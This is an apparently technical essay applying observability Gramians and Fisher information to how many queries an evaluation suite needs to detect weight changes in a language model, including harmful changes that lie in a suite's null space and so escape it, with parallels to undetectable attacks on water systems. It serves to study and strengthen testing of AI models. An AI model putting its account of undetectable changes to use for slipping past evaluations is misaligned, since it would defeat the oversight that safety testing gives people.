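Suppose a model has three weights, and a tester has two probes with the Jacobians (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The readings have independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, so F equals W. Adding the outer products of each Jacobian with itself gives the matrix with rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Its upper left 2×2 block is the cart's matrix, so the eigenvalues are 2.618, 0.382 and 0. The table lists the response to a change of length one along each eigenvector.

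| Weight change | Response to (1, 0, 0) | Response to (1, 1, 0) | Sum of squares | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.851, 0.526, 0) | 0.851 | 1.376 | 2.618 | 1.309 |
| (0.526, −0.851, 0) | 0.526 | −0.325 | 0.382 | 0.191 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third weight is unobservable. Running each probe 100 times multiplies the eigenvalues by 100, to 261.8, 38.2 and 0, so repetition makes weak responses easier to detect but leaves the third weight unobservable. Adding a probe with the Jacobian (1, 1, 1) and running each probe once gives the eigenvalues 5.05, 0.64 and 0.31, so every direction is observable.

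Engineers usually summarize a Gramian with two numbers that Arthur Krener and Kayo Ide introduced. The unobservability index is the reciprocal of the smallest eigenvalue, and the estimation condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. Both are infinite for the two-probe suite and for any practical suite on a large model. But both concern reconstructing the entire state, and to detect a change, a tester needs only δᵀWδ to be large for the changes that matter.

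### What a count of directions can establish

The rank of W, like that of the Jacobian, cannot exceed the number of recorded outputs. If a test suite scores 1,000 prompts with one number each, the rank is at most 1,000, whichever prompts the tester chooses. In a model with 8 billion weights, that leaves at least 7,999,999,000 independent directions unobservable.

For most ReLU networks, even recording as many numbers as there are weights would not give full rank. Yang and colleagues show that when the outgoing weights can vary, the Jacobian's column for a neuron's outgoing weight is always a linear combination of the columns for its incoming weights and bias, so the rank condition fails for every choice of inputs. This happens because of the rescaling described earlier.

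The number of unobservable directions does not by itself show danger. Many of them don't change the network's output on any input, so neither a better suite nor a user could detect them. Even a suite that responded to all 52 directions that affect the outputs of Konda's 96-weight network would have a Gramian with a 44-dimensional null space.

The known symmetries of real language models explain only a small part of the count, for example about 1% in GPT-2 Small. The rest of a small suite's null space may contain changes that would alter the response to some other prompt and changes whose effects are too weak to matter anywhere, and the rank doesn't distinguish between them.

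The Gramian's rank also doesn't show which directions the suite covers. If every dangerous change to some model had to lower one particular refusal score, a single prompt that measured that score would respond to all of them, even though its Gramian had rank one. A suite of rank 200,000 could still miss the only direction that mattered. Whether a suite is safe to rely on depends on how much harmful changes overlap with its null space and weak directions.

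### Estimating the Gramian of a large model

For 8 billion weights, W has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries and would fill about 128 exabytes at two bytes per entry. A tester with access to the weights can still get most of the information in W without storing the full matrix.

Finite differences are the simplest approach. Engineers with a simulator but no usable equations run the system once with a state variable raised by a small ε and once with it lowered by ε, then divide the difference in outputs by 2ε. Doing this for every variable gives an approximate Jacobian, and from it an empirical observability Gramian. The open-source software described in *emgr* (Himpe, 2016) repeats the procedure with perturbations of several sizes and averages the results.

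Perturbing 8 billion weights one at a time would take 16 billion runs of the suite. But measuring the response to one specific change δ, such as the difference between a model and its fine-tuned version, takes only two. The tester runs the suite at θ₀ + εδ and at θ₀ − εδ, then divides the difference in outputs by 2ε to approximate Jδ, where J stacks the Jacobians of all the probes. The sum of the squared entries of Jδ is δᵀWδ. If ε is too large, the linear approximation becomes inaccurate, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate the result. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, a change of less than about 0.2% of a weight's value is rounded away.

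Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients during training, does not require choosing ε. It computes the product Jv directly for any direction v, using about as much computation as a few runs of the model on each prompt. Wu recommends these Jacobian–vector products because the full Jacobian of a large model is too big to build. Running the calculation backward gives uᵀJ for a chosen combination u of the outputs, and combining the two gives Wv = Jᵀ(Jv).

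Repeated multiplication by W then finds the most observable direction. In the three-weight example, starting from (1, 1, 1), the successive products are (3, 2, 0), (8, 5, 0) and (21, 13, 0). The entry for the third weight becomes zero at the first step. The ratio of the other two entries approaches 1.618, their ratio in the top eigenvector, and the length of the vector grows at each step by a factor that approaches 2.618, the top eigenvalue.

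If a suite records only 1,000 numbers, the tester can take a further shortcut by computing JJᵀ instead of W. This matrix has one row and column per recorded number, so it is only 1,000 by 1,000, but it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as W. In the three-weight example, JJᵀ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its eigenvalues are again 2.618 and 0.382. Machine-learning researchers call this matrix the empirical neural tangent kernel. Each entry is the dot product of two gradients, so the tester needs 1,000 gradients but doesn't have to build a matrix with billions of rows and columns.

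Another way to shrink the problem is to consider only some kinds of change. Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change in a weight matrix to a product BA of two thin matrices. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. A change of rank 8 uses 65,536 numbers, and if A stays fixed, the change depends linearly on the 32,768 numbers in B. Let P be the matrix that turns those numbers into a weight change. The Gramian for this family of changes is PᵀWP, which has about a billion entries and fits in a computer's memory, but it contains no information about changes outside the family.

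Random sketches reduce the computation needed when each prompt has many outputs. A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and running a separate backward calculation for each would be slow. The tester can instead draw a vector u whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and compute the single row uᵀJᵢ. Multiplying the transpose of this row by the row gives JᵢᵀJᵢ on average, because the cross terms average to zero. For Fisher information, the tester draws a token from the model's own probabilities and uses the gradient of its log-probability. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) computes Jacobians exactly for image classifiers with ten classes, but suggests random projections or a sample of the logits for networks with more outputs.

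### Gramians computed on neural networks

Most recent work that applies Gramians to neural networks treats the hidden activations as the state and holds the weights fixed. The results show which internal signals affect the output, but they do not directly measure whether a change in the weights would change a test's result.

Hamadouche and Hussain used Gramians to make networks smaller. For each hidden layer, they averaged JᵀJ over a sample of inputs, where J is now the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the layer's activations, and counted how many eigenvalues made up 99.99% of the total. In a classifier of handwritten digits with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this rank was 218, 218, 215 and 10. The last rank is so low because a fixed linear map turns the final activations into ten logits, so all 256 sampled images contribute the same ten rows, as repeated English toxin questions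 did in the toy model. They cut the number of hidden neurons from 1,024 to 277 by combining observability with a measure of how much the data excites each direction, and accuracy fell from 96.60% to 95.45%.

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, computes Gramians of hidden activations at a single input to find which neurons matter at that input. The examples are tiny, and one has four hidden neurons. Moon's definition counts only the last hidden layer as directly observable, so neurons in earlier layers get an observability of zero even though they affect the output through later layers.

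Other work studies models whose hidden state evolves over time. *Observability conditions for neural state-space models* (2025) develops ways to ensure that the outputs of such a model determine its initial hidden state, and notes that some are computationally expensive. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) studies Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running state from token to token. The paper scores each token's influence on all later outputs with a backward calculation modeled on the observability Gramian.

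*On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (2026) applies an observability Gramian to a theory of grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. The Gramian's null space consists of initial states that have no effect on an observed signal over some interval. The paper shows that these states also contribute nothing to a measure of accumulated effect on evaluation. But an observable state may also contribute nothing. A test suite has the same weakness when it responds to a change that doesn't affect safety.

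Yang and colleagues do treat the weights as the state, but they do so to train small networks. One example network has a single input u, no biases, three hidden ReLU neurons with incoming weights a, b and c, and outgoing weights fixed at 1. If a and b are positive and c is negative, the output is (a + b)u for positive inputs and cu for negative ones. Tests can determine c and the sum a + b, but not a and b separately, no matter how many inputs they use. The training method therefore updates only the observable part of the weights, which is the part that the current batch of data can determine.

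They also give conditions under which a network with one hidden layer and fixed outgoing weights is locally observable. Under these conditions, if the network has m input units, n hidden neurons and no biases, mn suitably chosen test inputs are enough to give full rank. None of these papers computes a weight Gramian for a language model's evaluation suite.

### Where the approximation fails

The Gramian is based on a linear approximation of how outputs change with the weights. When the toy refusal model's log-odds on a prompt fall from 3 to 0, the formula ½δᵀFδ gives a KL divergence of 0.20, but the true value is 0.50. The estimate is too low because the formula uses the slope at the baseline, where the model is nearly certain and a sampled response gives little information.

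A direction in the null space can also affect the outputs once the change is large enough. Wu describes changes in the null space as leaving the output the same "regardless of magnitude", which is true of the linear approximation but not of the network. In the one-neuron network with weights 2 and 3, the direction (2, −3) is unobservable. Moving along it by a fraction t gives an output at x = 1 of

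(2 + 2t)(3 − 3t) = 6(1 − t²).

For t = 0.01 the output falls from 6 to 5.9994, but for t = 0.5 it falls to 4.5. To keep the output constant, the weights would have to follow the curve w₁w₂ = 6 rather than its tangent.

How large a weight change the first-order approximation can handle depends on the network. Yang and colleagues analyze ReLU networks with fixed outgoing weights, where the Jacobian stays constant until some neuron switches on or off for one of the test inputs. Until then, the approximation gives the exact change in the network's outputs.

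When a test suite only scores whether the model's most likely token is right, the score changes only if a different token becomes the most likely. The score's Jacobian is therefore zero almost everywhere, and so is the Gramian, even though a large enough weight change can make every correct answer wrong. For such a suite, a tester has to build the Gramian from the underlying logits, which contain more information than the score.

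Even a full-rank Gramian would establish only local identifiability. Islam and Bhadani (2026) note a corresponding limit for hidden states in *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs*. Distant states can produce identical outputs even when the Gramian has full rank along the tested path.

Every Gramian is also specific to the inputs used to compute it. Inputs can affect observability in a nonlinear system, though not in a linear one. Powel and Morgansen give the example of a unicycle whose position is the only measurement. While the unicycle stands still, its direction can't be determined from its position, and the smallest singular value of the Gramian is zero. When it accelerates, that value rises to 2.44, above the estimated observability threshold of 1.68.

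Prompts play the same role for a language model, so if no probe activates a neuron, the Gramian entries for its outgoing weights are all zero. The Gramian also doesn't distinguish between output changes of the same size, so judging whether the missed changes are dangerous requires comparing it with a separate measure of harm.

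## How many queries does it take to notice a small change?

If δᵀWδ is greater than zero, a tester who repeats the suite enough times will notice the change δ. That might take fifty repeats or fifty million, depending on how large the response is relative to the noise.

In system identification, this question concerns practical identifiability. Structural identifiability assumes perfect data, and the survey *Observability, Identifiability and Epidemiology* (2020) points out that a structurally identifiable model's parameters can still be undetermined when the data are finite and noisy. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) calls a model practically identifiable from a given data set if every estimated parameter has a finite confidence interval. More measurements of the same kind can make an infinite interval finite, unless the parameter is structurally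 non-identifiable.

The term "practical identifiability" has no agreed definition. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) proposes a definition under which all parameters are practically identifiable exactly when the Fisher information matrix is invertible. Wieland and colleagues had already warned against relying on that matrix in nonlinear models. In one of their examples from synthetic biology, the matrix gives a finite interval for a parameter whose true interval is infinite.

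If a tester repeats a suite n times, the standard error of an estimate along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ is 1/√(nλ). For the two-probe suite on the three-weight model, 100 repeats give a standard error of 0.062 along the strongest direction and 0.162 along the weakest detectable one. The standard error for the third weight is infinite. A tester can notice a change when it is large relative to the standard error in its direction.

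### The best possible test

Chauvin and colleagues make this exact in their 2026 paper. They consider a tester who knows the baseline's token probabilities for a prompt and draws the first output token n times, independently, from the current model. For a specified change, the most powerful test compares how probable the observed tokens are under the changed and unchanged models. Their Theorem 3.1 gives its power as n grows and the change shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. (If the change stayed the same size, any visible change would eventually be certain to show, and the limit would be uninformative.) In terms of the Fisher information matrix F, the result is

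power ≈ Φ(√(n δᵀFδ) − 1.645)

for a false-alarm rate of 5%, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The formula comes from the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which is approximately normal with variance D = nδᵀFδ. Its mean is −D/2 if the model is unchanged and +D/2 if it has changed, so the two means are √D standard deviations apart. To keep false alarms at 5%, the tester sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the lower mean, which is √D − 1.645 standard deviations below the upper mean.

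The prompt, the weights and the direction of change affect the power only through δᵀFδ. For 80% power, √D − 1.645 must equal 0.842, because a standard normal variable falls below 0.842 80% of the time. So √D is 2.487, D is 6.18, and the number of repeats is

n ≈ 6.18 / δᵀFδ.

Put another way, the change must be about two and a half standard errors long.

In the three-weight model, a change of length 0.1 along the strongest direction gives δᵀFδ = 0.01 × 2.618 = 0.02618, so the tester needs about 236 repeats. Along the weakest visible direction, the tester needs about 1,619. Each repeat runs both probes, so it takes two queries. Halving the length of a visible change quadruples the number of repeats needed. Along the third weight, δᵀFδ is zero, so the tester cannot detect the change with any number of repeats.

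The number of responses needed to notice a small change depends heavily on the prompt. Suppose the toy refusal model's log-odds of refusal fall by 0.1 and the tester sees only sampled responses. The tester needs about 13,700 responses to notice the change on a prompt where the log-odds started at 3, but only about 2,470 on a prompt where the odds started even. Border inputs, which are prompts on which two tokens are almost tied, are based on the same idea.

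### Assumptions that raise the cost

The theorem assumes the baseline probabilities are known. If a tester has to estimate them from earlier samples, both sets of samples contain noise. This doubles the variance of the comparison, so each set needs twice as many repeats. Along the strongest direction, that means 472 before the possible change and 472 after. The theorem also assumes independent draws. If the serving hardware introduces a shared error into readings taken in the same hour, a thousand of those readings may contain little more information than ten.

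The approximation KL ≈ ½δᵀFδ also assumes that the change is small. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested it for small changes to activations, using the corresponding Fisher matrix. In 99 measurements on 11 models, the median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, with a range of 0.948 to 1.224.

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested the linear approximation on weight changes as large as those of real training. They trained a language model with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens. At various checkpoints, they replaced the model with its linear approximation, continued training, and evaluated the resulting weights in the real network. When they did this 90% of the way through training, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for another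 300 million tokens, but when they started halfway through, it stayed that accurate for only 30 to 70 million. The loss is an average over many texts, though, so individual outputs may depart from the linear prediction sooner.

Dropping the assumption that the tester knows which change to look for increases the required number of queries the most. If the direction is known up to its sign, the test has to allow for both signs, and the 6.18 in the formula becomes 7.85. If the change could lie anywhere among r visible directions, the tester can measure the departure from baseline along each one in standard errors and sum the squares. Under the null hypothesis, this sum has mean r and standard deviation √(2r). A real change adds nδᵀFδ to the mean, which has to stand out against noise from all r directions.

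| What the tester knows | Required nδᵀFδ | Cost relative to a known direction |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and sign | 6.18 | 1 |
| Direction only | 7.85 | 1.3 |
| One of 2 dimensions | 9.63 | 1.6 |
| One of 10 dimensions | 16.2 | 2.6 |
| One of 100 dimensions | 41 | 6.6 |
| One of 1,000 dimensions | 117 | 19 |

Here "one of 10 dimensions" means any direction in a 10-dimensional space. The three-weight model has two visible dimensions, so the number of repeats needed rises from 236 to 368 along the strongest direction and from 1,619 to 2,522 along the weakest.

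For large r, the number of queries needed grows only roughly as √r. Prior knowledge reduces it. A tester who can list 100 suspected changes can test for each one at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, which keeps the overall rate at or below 5%. The required nδᵀFδ is then 17.1, regardless of how many dimensions the suite can detect.

### Sloppiness

The number of repeats needed to notice a change of fixed length is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue along its direction. In many scientific models, which physicists call sloppy, each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor. If every eigenvalue is half the previous one, the twenty-first is about a million times smaller than the first, so noticing a change of the same length along its eigenvector takes about a million times as many repeats.

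Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, found this pattern in an image classifier with about 270,000 weights. It had a few large eigenvalues, about as many as there were image classes. The rest were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale across thousands of dimensions. This even spread emerged during training on real labels. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the network still learned to fit them perfectly, but training produced more moderate and large eigenvalues and fewer of the smallest ones.

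That contrast fits the argument in Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, that deep networks are sloppy because their data and tasks are. Older sloppy models can produce only a limited range of predictions, whereas deep networks can fit almost anything. Mao and colleagues show that features of images, text and sound also have correlation matrices with eigenvalues spread over a huge range. They cite earlier work on image classifiers with 0.6 million to 50 million weights, in which 50 dimensions captured 98% of the structure of the distances between the networks' predictions during training.

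In language models, the eigenvalues appear to decay much more slowly than geometrically. Meterez and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which for next-token prediction is the Fisher matrix, down to values about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. The tail followed a power law, with the eigenvalue at rank i roughly proportional to i^(−0.96), so it falls by a factor of only about 83 between rank 100,000 and rank 10 million. Picozzi also found eigenvalues roughly proportional to 1/i over the first 80 or so ranks in models of up to 6.9 billion weights, but for changes to activations rather than weights.

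For much larger models, little is known about the tail. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the spectrum of a related matrix, the Hessian of the loss, for an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. It uses ten matrix–vector products, whereas Meterez and colleagues used 1,200. By their rule of thumb, ten products can resolve only eigenvalues larger than about a hundredth of the largest.

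It would be a mistake to treat the weak directions as unimportant. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, made an image classifier memorize 500 images of random noise with random labels. They then kept only the part of its first layer's weights that lay along the top 45 or so Fisher eigenvectors. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed near its maximum, but accuracy on the memorized images, originally 100%, fell below 30%. (In the last layer, the same procedure did not separate the two kinds of image.)

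Bernstein and colleagues attribute this to averaging. F is an average over examples, so a direction that matters for only one example contributes little to it. A test suite has the same problem. If a change affects the model's response to only one prompt in 1,000, the tester has to run 1,000 queries to get the information that one affected prompt provides.

The parameters of a sloppy model can sometimes be estimated precisely, although some biologists took sloppiness to mean that they couldn't be estimated at all. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto, 2014) gives the example of a biochemical pathway model with 16 unknown parameters. After well-chosen experiments, the model was still sloppy, but its confidence intervals averaged 4.7% of the parameter values, and the widest was 10.5%.

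Sloppiness is a ratio between eigenvalues, while precision depends on their absolute size. Halving every axis of the confidence region therefore makes every estimate twice as precise but leaves the sloppiness unchanged. In a model of six interacting genes, the experiments that Chis and colleagues chose to minimize sloppiness gave a wider average interval (22.8%) than those chosen to maximize the smallest eigenvalue (16.9%).

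This objection is correct and also applies to language models, because the number of queries needed to detect a change depends on δᵀFδ, not on the ratio between eigenvalues. But Chis and colleagues relied on having enough measurements to constrain all 16 parameters. When a test suite is run on a large model, most directions have an eigenvalue of exactly zero.

### What a score throws away

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. After a weight change, 30 of its correct answers become wrong and 30 of its wrong answers become correct. The score is still 900, although 60 results have changed. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, compares the number of changes in each direction, so it would not detect the change either. A tester who kept the individual results could count all the changes. A count of 60 is far more than chance would explain if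 two runs of the unchanged model typically differ on about 10 questions, but it is no evidence of a weight change if they typically differ on 60.

The average score misses any weight change that raises some questions' pass probabilities and lowers others by the same total, because such a change is in the null space of the score's Jacobian. That Jacobian has a single row, the average of the rows for the individual questions. A suite that records each question's pass probability separately has up to 1,000 independent rows.

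The general principle is the data-processing inequality. Let P and Q be the distributions of the full record before and after a change, and let T be any rule for turning the full record into a coarser one. Then

KL(T(P) ‖ T(Q)) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q).

For small changes, δᵀFδ is therefore never larger when computed from the coarser record than from the full one, so scoring cannot reduce the number of repeats that the best test for a known change needs. Scoring loses no information only if the change multiplies the probabilities of all the outcomes merged into one score by the same factor.

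Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and A is correct. After a change, B and C swap probabilities. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.041, and about 75 sampled answers would be enough for a tester who knows to look for this swap. If the tester records only whether each answer is right or wrong, the divergence is zero. Picozzi gives an example with real models, in which reducing each next-token distribution to a distribution over the first byte of the following text shrank the divergence between every pair.

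A score can still be the better statistic when the tester doesn't know what to look for. If all 1,000 questions start with the same pass probability and a change lowers each by the same small amount, the average captures the whole effect. A test on the average then requires an nδᵀFδ of 6.18, while a test for changes in any of the 1,000 dimensions requires 117. This is consistent with the inequality, which concerns the information in the record rather than how efficiently a given test uses it. A tester who stores every answer can run both tests, with a small correction for doing so.

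For the pass rate, δᵀFδ per question is the squared drop divided by p(1 − p), where p is the baseline pass rate. The 100-question suite described earlier was therefore far too small to notice a drop from 90% to 87%, which takes about 6.18 × 0.09 / 0.0009 = 618 questions if the baseline rate is known exactly. If the baseline has to be estimated from its own run, each run needs about twice as many.

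Adding prompts to an evaluation does not remove the variation between training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same harmless data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one version fulfilled 73% of 440 unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82%. To tell whether a new training dataset made a model less safe, an evaluator has to treat differences between seeds as noise. Measuring that noise takes more training runs, because extra prompts only make each version's score more precise.

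### Behavior that almost never happens

For rare behavior, a tester may simply want to see it once. If each response shows the behavior independently with probability p, the probability that n responses all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 responses therefore takes about 30,000 queries to see at least once with 95% confidence.

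If a tester sees no harmful response in n independent queries, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of one is about 3/n. Seeing no harmful responses to 440 prompts is therefore compatible with a rate of about one in every 147 queries, even if users' prompts are exactly like the test's.

Noticing that a rare behavior has become more common takes more queries than seeing it once. Suppose its rate doubles from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. Even if the old rate is known exactly, the 6.18 rule gives about 62,000 queries, which is too few because the normal approximation is poor at such small counts. An exact calculation with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, gives about 91,000 queries for 80% power.

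These numbers apply when a tester samples responses in the ordinary way and counts how often the behavior appears. Importance sampling, which makes rare outputs more common and corrects for it afterward, can reduce the number of queries needed. If the behavior depends on a single token and the service reports that token's log probability, the tester can read a probability of one in 10,000 from one query.

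## When does a harmful change escape a test suite?

The number of queries a tester needs depends on δᵀWδ, the suite's squared response to a weight change δ. This quantity does not measure harm. A change with a small δᵀWδ may be harmless everywhere, or it may remove the model's refusals on questions that the suite leaves out. A tester needs a second matrix that measures harm to tell these cases apart.

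### A Gramian for harm

The harm Gramian H has the same form as W but uses different inputs. The tester lists inputs that matter for safety in use, such as requests for help with making a toxin, and picks the outputs on which harm depends, such as the log-odds of refusal. If Kⱼ is the Jacobian of those outputs on input j, then

H = Σ KⱼᵀKⱼ, summed over the safety-relevant inputs,

and δᵀHδ is the squared first-order change in the safety-relevant outputs. Multiplying a term by a positive number gives more weight to an input that is more dangerous or more common.

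Engineers already weigh errors by their consequences. *Applications Oriented Input Design in Time-Domain Through Cyclic Methods* (2014) describes an "application cost", which measures how much errors in a model's parameters degrade performance and is lowest at the parameters' true values. The engineer sets a maximum acceptable application cost, approximates the set of acceptable parameters by an ellipsoid, and designs the experiment so that its estimates are accurate enough for the intended use. H defines a similar ellipsoid around the baseline weights.

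The English-only suite misses the change δ = (−3, +3) in the toy refusal model. If the French toxin question is the safety-relevant input, this change gives δᵀHδ = 9.

### The escape condition

A harmful change can be invisible to first order exactly when some direction lies in the null space of W but not in that of H. Wu makes a similar point, that a monitor of outputs cannot distinguish two perturbations that differ only by a null-space component. But Wu considers a single set of outputs, and harm can escape only if the outputs that matter differ from those the tester records.

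One can also check the condition on the gradients themselves. No harmful direction escapes if the gradient k of every safety-relevant output is a weighted sum of the gradients of the suite's recorded outputs,

k = c₁j₁ + c₂j₂ + …,

because a change that produces no response on any probe then produces none on the harmful input either. Take the three-weight model with the probes (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). A harmful input with the Jacobian (0, 1, 0) is the second probe minus the first, so the suite covers it without containing it. A harmful input with the Jacobian (0, 0, 1) is not a combination of the probes, so a change to the third weight escapes.

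If no harmful change escapes completely, the suite's response limits how large the response on the harmful input can be. The response on the harmful input is the sum of the probe responses, each multiplied by its coefficient cᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that sum is at most Σcᵢ² times the sum of the squared probe responses. When the coefficients are chosen to make Σcᵢ² as small as possible, some change reaches this limit. For the harmful input (0, 1, 0), the coefficients are −1 and 1, so the squared response on that input is at most twice the sum of the squared probe responses. The change (−1, 2, 0) reaches this limit because its probe responses are −1 and 1, whose squares sum to 2, and its squared response on the harmful input is 4.

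For several safety-relevant outputs together, the maximum ratio is the largest eigenvalue of W⁺H, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. The pseudoinverse inverts W on the directions that W does not send to zero, and gives zero on the rest. Maximizing δᵀHδ with δᵀWδ fixed at 1 leads to the equation Hδ = λWδ, and the maximum is the largest λ that satisfies it.

This formula is misleading unless one first rules out a complete escape. With the two-probe suite and the harmful input (0, 0, 1), the linear model allows unlimited harm with no signal. But W⁺H is the zero matrix, so its largest eigenvalue is 0, which wrongly suggests that no harm can go undetected.

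### A factor of 100

Adding a faint probe with gradient (0, 0, 0.1) makes the suite respond to changes in the third weight, so no change escapes it completely any more. A change of 1 in that weight moves the probe's output by 0.1 and the harmful output by 1. Squaring these gives a suite signal of 0.01 and a harm signal of 1. The harm signal is 100 times as large because the harmful gradient is 10 times the probe's, and 10² = 100.

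The number of queries needed is proportional to this ratio. If each reading has noise of variance 1 and the tester knows which direction to look for, detecting this change with 80% power takes 6.18 / 0.01 = 618 repeats of the suite. Asking the harmful question itself would take about seven queries. Repeating the first two probes doesn't help, but repeating the faint probe 100 times raises its contribution to W from 0.01 to 1 and lowers the ratio to 1.

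The calculation assumes that

- the change is small enough for the linear approximation to hold;
- the tester can compute gradients, which requires the weights;
- the list of safety-relevant inputs is complete, so it says nothing about behavior that depends on a special input missing from the list;
- squared output changes are a fair measure of harm, although squaring treats a rise in refusals like an equal fall;
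- whoever changes the weights can move them in any direction.

If the suite's readings differ in noise, the Fisher matrix F should replace W.

The ratio of harm to visible signal does not depend on the units of the weights, so it avoids a weakness of the plain Gramian W, whose eigenvalues do. In the one-neuron network with weights 2 and 3, with x = 1 as the probe and x = 5 as the harmful input, the Jacobians are (3, 2) and (15, 10), and the ratio is 25. In the rescaled copy, with weights 20 and 0.3, the Jacobians are (0.3, 20) and (1.5, 100), and the ratio is again 25.

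For a large language model, the tester can again use the shortcut that avoids building W. With 1,000 recorded outputs and 100 safety-relevant ones, the tester needs 1,100 gradients and the dot products between them.

The yes-or-no condition has little practical use at that scale because the answer will almost always be yes. Any practical suite covers a tiny share of the model's dimensions, and the gradient for a new prompt will hardly ever lie exactly within that share. Measuring how much of the harmful gradient the suite leaves uncovered is more informative. If the harmful input has the Jacobian (0, 1, 0.1), the two-probe suite leaves only (0, 0, 0.1) uncovered, so an invisible change must have length at least 10 to move the harmful output by 1. For (0, 0, 1), length 1 is enough. When the uncovered part is small, an invisible change may have to be so large that the linear approximation fails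 before the harm becomes serious.

### The parallel in control theory

Control engineers face the same problem when someone attacks a power grid or a water system. In *Efficiently Computing the Cyclic Output-to-Output Gain*, Arnström and Teixeira (2025) consider a system with two outputs, a performance measure that rises with damage and a signal from an anomaly detector. The output-to-output gain is the greatest total squared damage an attacker can cause while the detector's total squared signal stays at or below 1. One version of this gain equals the largest λ, across all frequencies, that solves an equation of the form Hδ = λWδ. Checking every frequency would be slow, so they choose a value for λ, use the eigenvalues of another matrix to find the frequencies at which λ reaches it, and raise the value until there are none.

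Their example is a laboratory system of four connected water tanks. The gain is finite for a physical attack on one tank but infinite for an attack on the equipment that controls the flow. They make the second gain finite by penalizing the size of the attack, so that the detector's signal plus ε times the squared size of the attack must stay at or below 1. For weights, the equivalent is to replace W with W + εI, where I is the identity matrix. With ε = 0.01, the original two-probe suite gives a ratio of 100 for the harmful input (0, 0, 1), the same as with the faint probe. However, ε brings back the dependence on the units of the weights.

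Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider an attacker who knows a linear system completely and can add signals to its state and measurements. They prove that an attack is undetectable exactly when it excites only the system's zero dynamics, the internal motions that are possible while the measured output stays at zero.

Suppose an upper tank drains into a lower tank, and only the lower tank has a level sensor. A thief takes water from the upper tank and pumps exactly enough of it into the lower tank to replace the lost flow. The sensor reading is the same as it would have been without the theft, even as the upper tank empties. If output and state are measured as departures from normal operation, the output stays at zero while the state changes. Pasqualetti and his coauthors design such an attack, which steals water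 from a reservoir in a simulated supply network. *Fundamental limitations of sensitivity metrics for anomaly impact analysis in LTI systems* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that certain zeros of a system, the frequencies at which its output can vanish, also limit the output-to-output gain.

The zero dynamics correspond to the null space of W, but the analogy doesn't extend to another theorem in the same paper. The theorem is that a monitor that injects its own test signals into the system can do no better against a worst-case attack than a passive monitor. In a linear system, the output is the effect of the attack plus the effect of the test signal, so if the attack has zero effect, no test signal can reveal it. A prompt, however, multiplies a weight change rather than adding to it. In the toy refusal model, a change δ moves the log-odds by δ₁u₁ + δ₂u₂, where u₁ and u₂ describe the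 question. Switching from English to French sets u₂ to 0, which removes the term that was hiding the change. New prompts can therefore reveal weight changes that old ones missed, provided that they test a new direction of weight change.

### Why a stronger probe does not replace a new one

Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, prove a version of this for tests that alter an input and check how the answer moves. Their case is a model that watches a video of a falling droplet next to a ruler and reports its speed. The answer should depend on the distance in pixels m, the millimeters per pixel c that the ruler implies, and the frame rate f stated in the prompt. They suppose that the model's answer has the form

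κ · mᵃ · cᵇ · fᵉ,

where κ is a constant. A model that measures correctly has a = b = e = 1. A model that ignores the ruler has b = 0, and one that always gives the same answer has all three exponents at 0.

Relabeling the ruler so that c becomes αc multiplies the answer by αᵇ. The answer doesn't change for a model that tracks the droplet but ignores the ruler, or for a model that always gives the same answer. A larger relabeling factor can't distinguish these two models, because b is zero for both. Enlarging the whole frame by a factor s can, because it multiplies m by s and divides c by s, which multiplies the answer by sᵃ⁻ᵇ. But enlarging alone can't distinguish the constant model from the correct one, because a − b is zero for both.

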